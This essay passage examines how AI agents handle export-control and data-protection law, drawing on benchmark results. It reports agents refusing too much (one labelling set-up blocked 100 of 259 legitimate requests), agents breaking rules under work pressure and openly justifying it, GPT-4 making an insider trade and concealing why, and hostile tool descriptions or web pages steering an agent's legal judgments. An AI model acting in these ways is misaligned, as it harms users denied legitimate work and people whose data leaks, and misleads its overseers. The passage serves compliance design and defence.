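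The agents were better at protecting information that looks sensitive. On average they leaked 17.1% of the credit card details and 29.4% of the US social security numbers, but 76.5% of the travel bookings and 84.7% of the personal preferences. Similarly, they broke general GDPR provisions, such as the requirement of a lawful basis, more often than the special rules for health data. If this pattern carries over to export control, it is discouraging, because controlled technical data, such as the tolerance on a bore, may not look sensitive.

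In *EU-Agent-Bench*, Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents break EU law when the user makes an innocent request. They wrote 60 requests in six areas of law, used software to reword them into 600, and ran each ten times on seven models. In a data protection scenario, an insurer's agent has to summarise a dashcam video and can choose whether the software also detects voices. The seven models acted lawfully in between 38% and 55% of runs. Adding the text of the relevant law to the instructions of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, barely changed its results.

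The benchmark's instructions told agents to be as comprehensive as possible and included the line "Do not ask for permission", so it did not test whether they would have asked, which may be the behavior most worth testing. The researchers accept that some choices the benchmark counts as illegal could be lawful on other grounds. The models it tested are also now old.

Agents comply less under work pressure. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) presents a benchmark that checks each step an agent takes against rules drawn from regulations. Under pressure, agents often still finished their tasks but complied much less, and appeals to authority produced violations most reliably. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) also reports that agents tend to put the task ahead of legal limits. A buyer who writes "the director needs these quotations by noon" unintentionally applies much the same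 pressure.

*Got a Secret?* (2026) found that agents became more likely to disclose private information after seeing other agents do so. A purchasing agent might become less careful after a vendor's sub-agent sends it another customer's drawings.

### No test of export control or place

No public benchmark appears to test whether an agent can recognise export-controlled information or work out which country a data flow ends in. The data protection tools that Lichkovski and colleagues published have no setting for location. Guo and colleagues report results for several GDPR provisions but do not single out the transfer rules. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a large collection of legal cases, does cover those rules and could provide material for a test. However, a description of a past case is much easier to judge than a tool with no stated country.

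The nearest thing to a test on controlled technical content is the evaluation of TorchSight, a document classifier, in *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026). TorchSight runs on a company's own computer and sorts files into seven categories and 51 subcategories, including "military" and "weapons systems". It put 95% of 1,000 synthetic documents in the right category, against 75% to 80% for the commercial models tested. The local model scored 86% before fine-tuning, so the commercial models' lower scores may be partly due to the shared prompt, which Dobrovolskyi didn't tune for each of them. Much of the training data was also synthetic.

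Even a perfect score wouldn't settle the supplier's question, because no label in the set corresponds to a classification under the EAR or ITAR. A brochure for a fighter aircraft is military but uncontrolled, and the heat treatment of a plain-looking bracket may be controlled.

Specialists can take hours to classify one item, which is a strong objection to agents making legal judgements in the middle of a task. It is a weaker objection to agents stopping to ask, because an agent only needs to suspect that the notes might be controlled, and "heat treatment, military aircraft part" ought to be enough for that. A model may also do the specialist's reading in minutes, and could draft a classification for the compliance officer. Without a published test of how accurate such drafts are, the officer has no good reason to skip checking them.

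### Hostile text and needless refusals

If an agent decides what is lawful from what it reads, a thief can change its decision with a tool description that claims "all servers in Ohio" or a web page stating that the State Department has cleared a drawing for export. A fixed rule that ignores the text of the request can't be manipulated this way.

The supplier can keep most of the benefit by letting the agent add restrictions or stop calls, but never permit something that the host's rules forbid. Hostile text can then make the agent refuse too much, which is a nuisance, but it can't get a forbidden call through. The false claim about Ohio still does harm if the host's rules would have allowed the call and the agent was the only check left.

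Refusing too much also causes problems. In Thornton and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4's labels led to nine wrongful disclosures, the fewest of any configuration, but they also blocked 100 of the 259 requests that should have gone through. A nurse who can't open two in five of the records she needs will look for a way around the system. Just Security makes a similar point about export control, which covers so much of aerospace, manufacturing and electronics that a model refusing everything in those fields would be useless for legitimate engineering.

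An agent might also enforce rules more strictly than the authorities do. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues mention research on what would happen if automated monitoring replaced selective enforcement of the GDPR, and warn that rarely enforced rules could begin to have effects their makers never intended. A European agent that treated every foreign administrator's login as an unlawful transfer would have some support in the EDPB's wording, but it would stop work at many ordinary companies.

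### When the agent notices a breach

Suppose the agent works out that the translator is in Frankfurt, records this in its reasoning, and sends the notes anyway. The supplier has made an unlicensed export whether or not the agent identified the destination. But the supplier's logs now record that its software had done so, and BIS may argue that this amounts to knowledge. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) lists questions about knowledge among the classic concerns of agency law that AI agents revive.

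AI agents have knowingly broken rules in experiments. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) describes a purchasing test in which agents that broke company rules openly justified doing so. It contrasts this with an earlier experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader under pressure from its manager, made an illegal insider trade and then concealed the reason.

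A company would be unwise to prefer agents that never think about jurisdiction, because not knowing is seldom a defence to a civil penalty. It is better to have the agent flag a suspected problem in a fixed format, so that the host can stop the call and notify the compliance officer. Justifications stated openly in the agent's reasoning also help, because a program or a second model can search for them before the call goes out.

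### Whose law the agent should follow

An agent with legal judgement has to decide which country's law to apply. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, list possible bases for this choice, including where the system operates or has its servers, where its developer, deployer or user is located, and where the people affected by its actions are. They leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should make the choice. As technical aids, they suggest location data, contract terms, and databases of each country's law that a model can consult as it works. They call for tests of whether systems determine jurisdiction correctly.

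An agent handling regulated data seldom has to choose one country's law over another's. When the engineer in Toulouse asks about the bracket and about a French colleague's shift pattern, US export law covers the first answer and the GDPR covers the second. If one answer contains both, the agent has to satisfy both sets of rules, which usually means sending less. The laws conflict when one country orders a disclosure that another forbids. Lawyers can spend months on such a case, and an agent that settled it mid-task would be deciding which country's law its owner should break.

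The laws may be unjust. Scholars who favour law-following AI argue that laws are a more legitimate guide for agents than a developer's moral views because democracies enact them, and that laws are also more precise and come with courts to settle disputes. The democratic argument doesn't apply to a localisation law that an authoritarian government uses for surveillance. An agent might keep membership records for a human rights group in such a country. If it obeys the law and stores the list locally, the police can seize it. If it quietly moves the list abroad, it exposes local staff to prosecution for a decision they didn't make.

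Neither should be the agent's choice. It should tell the group's staff what the law requires and where the list would go, and do nothing until they decide. They have options the agent lacks, such as not keeping a list. A delay can also hurt people, but at least the people who bear the risk get to decide.

An agent may have to choose how to interpret even a single country's law. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues ask whether a law-following agent should follow a rule's wording or its purpose. The EAR's encryption exclusion depends on an "in-country security boundary", and the two methods could give different answers about an American company's server room in Singapore. A developer who trains the agent to prefer one method has in effect taken a legal position for every exporter that uses the model.

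### When a question is worth the interruption

Suppose the agent is about to send the German notes to a translator whose location it doesn't know. There is a 0.5% chance that the call is a breach, a breach would cost the supplier $200,000, and asking someone first would cost $10 in staff time and delay. Sending the notes without asking costs 0.005 × $200,000 = $1,000 on average, so asking is worth the $10 even if the person who answers would catch only one breach in a hundred.

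An agent should ask a reviewer when q × p × L is greater than c, where p is the chance of a breach, L is the cost of a breach, q is the share of breaches the reviewer catches, and c is the cost of asking. If the reviewer catches every breach, L is 200,000 and c is 10, the agent should ask when the chance of a breach is above 10 / 200,000, or one in 20,000.

The $200,000 is an assumption, a little over half the maximum civil penalty for one violation of the EAR. BIS closes many disclosures without a fine, but a company also pays lawyers and may lose contracts. The answer doesn't depend much on the figure, because asking the question would still save ten times what it costs if a breach cost only $20,000.

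With a threshold of one in 20,000, an agent would ask about almost everything it does. Suppose the supplier's agents typically make ten doubtful calls a day, each with a 0.5% risk, and 490 routine ones, each with a 0.01% risk. A routine call carries an average loss of $20, so a $10 question about it looks worthwhile too. The table compares asking about the ten doubtful calls with asking about all 500.

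| Policy | Breaches caught | Loss avoided per day | Cost of questions | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the 10 doubtful calls | 90% | $9,000 | $100 | $8,900 |
| Ask about all 500, reviewer stays careful | 90% | $17,820 | $5,000 | $12,820 |
| Ask about all 500, reviewer tires | 25% | $4,950 | $5,000 | −$50 |

Asking about everything is better than asking about the ten doubtful cases only if the reviewer still catches more than about 70% of breaches. At a minute per question, 500 questions take over eight hours, and nearly all of them have the same answer. The table's percentages are invented, and real ones would vary with the office and screen design, but few people would stay above 70% for long. Each question seems justified when judged alone because that ignores the attention it takes from the others.

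The supplier can ask fewer questions by asking about destinations instead of individual calls. For example, the host can store the answer to "May this translator receive controlled drawings?" and apply it to the next hundred calls. With eight outside tools and five kinds of restricted data, there are at most 40 such questions. The stored answers should expire after a few months, or when the operator changes its own suppliers.

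The agent also has to ask someone who can answer. The buyer doesn't know where the translator's servers are either, and will probably click yes, so the agent should ask whoever vets tools. If it contacts the compliance officer through a chat service and quotes the heat treatment to explain the problem, it has sent the controlled text to the chat company. The question should name the file and leave out its contents.

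### Inside the model, outside it, or both

Thornton and colleagues want the decision made entirely outside the model. In their design, an accountable person writes the policy, a fixed program applies it, and the model receives only what the person asking is allowed to see. The program never reads the wording of the request, so no wording can widen access. Its decisions matched the policy on all 2,520 requests, which confirms that they built it correctly but is not evidence that a given policy is wise.

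Their program controls what data the model receives, but not what the model does with it afterwards. That is enough for an assistant that answers questions inside a clinic, but not for the Ohio supplier, whose buyer is allowed to see the drawing and whose agent might then send it to Frankfurt. Fixed rules would also have to cover outgoing data, which would mean going back to label tracking, and label tracking tends to block harmless calls.

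Hardly anyone argues for leaving everything to the model. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a lower bound, alongside other safeguards and regulation of AI companies, and the law-following AI proposal is likewise meant to complement liability. But companies can still leave everything to the model in practice, by connecting an agent to a directory of tools and writing "comply with all applicable data protection law" in its instructions. The experiment in which the text of EU law barely changed an agent's behaviour gives reason to doubt that this set-up is enough, though it involved only one older model.

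Efficiency is a reason to let agents reason about jurisdiction themselves. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues point out that an agent would lose much of its usefulness if it had to consult a lawyer on every legal question, so it has to do some legal reasoning to be worth having. They also note how fast models have improved at legal tasks, which is a reason to repeat these tests on each new generation rather than treat the results as permanent.

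In the third arrangement, the agent raises flags and fixed rules determine the outcome. Thornton and colleagues suggest a version for documents, in which a model drafts the descriptive part of each label, a responsible person approves the part that grants access, and a program enforces the result. They haven't tested it, but it fits their finding that models describe documents better than they assign access.

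In the bracket example, the host would block known bad destinations without consulting the model. The agent would read the unlabelled German notes and flag them as possible production technology, and the host would treat them as controlled until the compliance officer reviewed them. The officer's decision would become a label, so the next agent to open the notes wouldn't have to recognise that they might be controlled.

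This arrangement still depends on the agent for anything that nobody has labelled. If the agent reads the notes without flagging them, and the translator is approved for ordinary text, the notes go out. Treating every unlabelled engineering file as controlled would close that gap but send far more questions to the officer. To estimate the trade-off before deciding, the supplier could mix a few dozen old controlled notes with ordinary ones on a test system with no outside connections, and count how many the agent flags.
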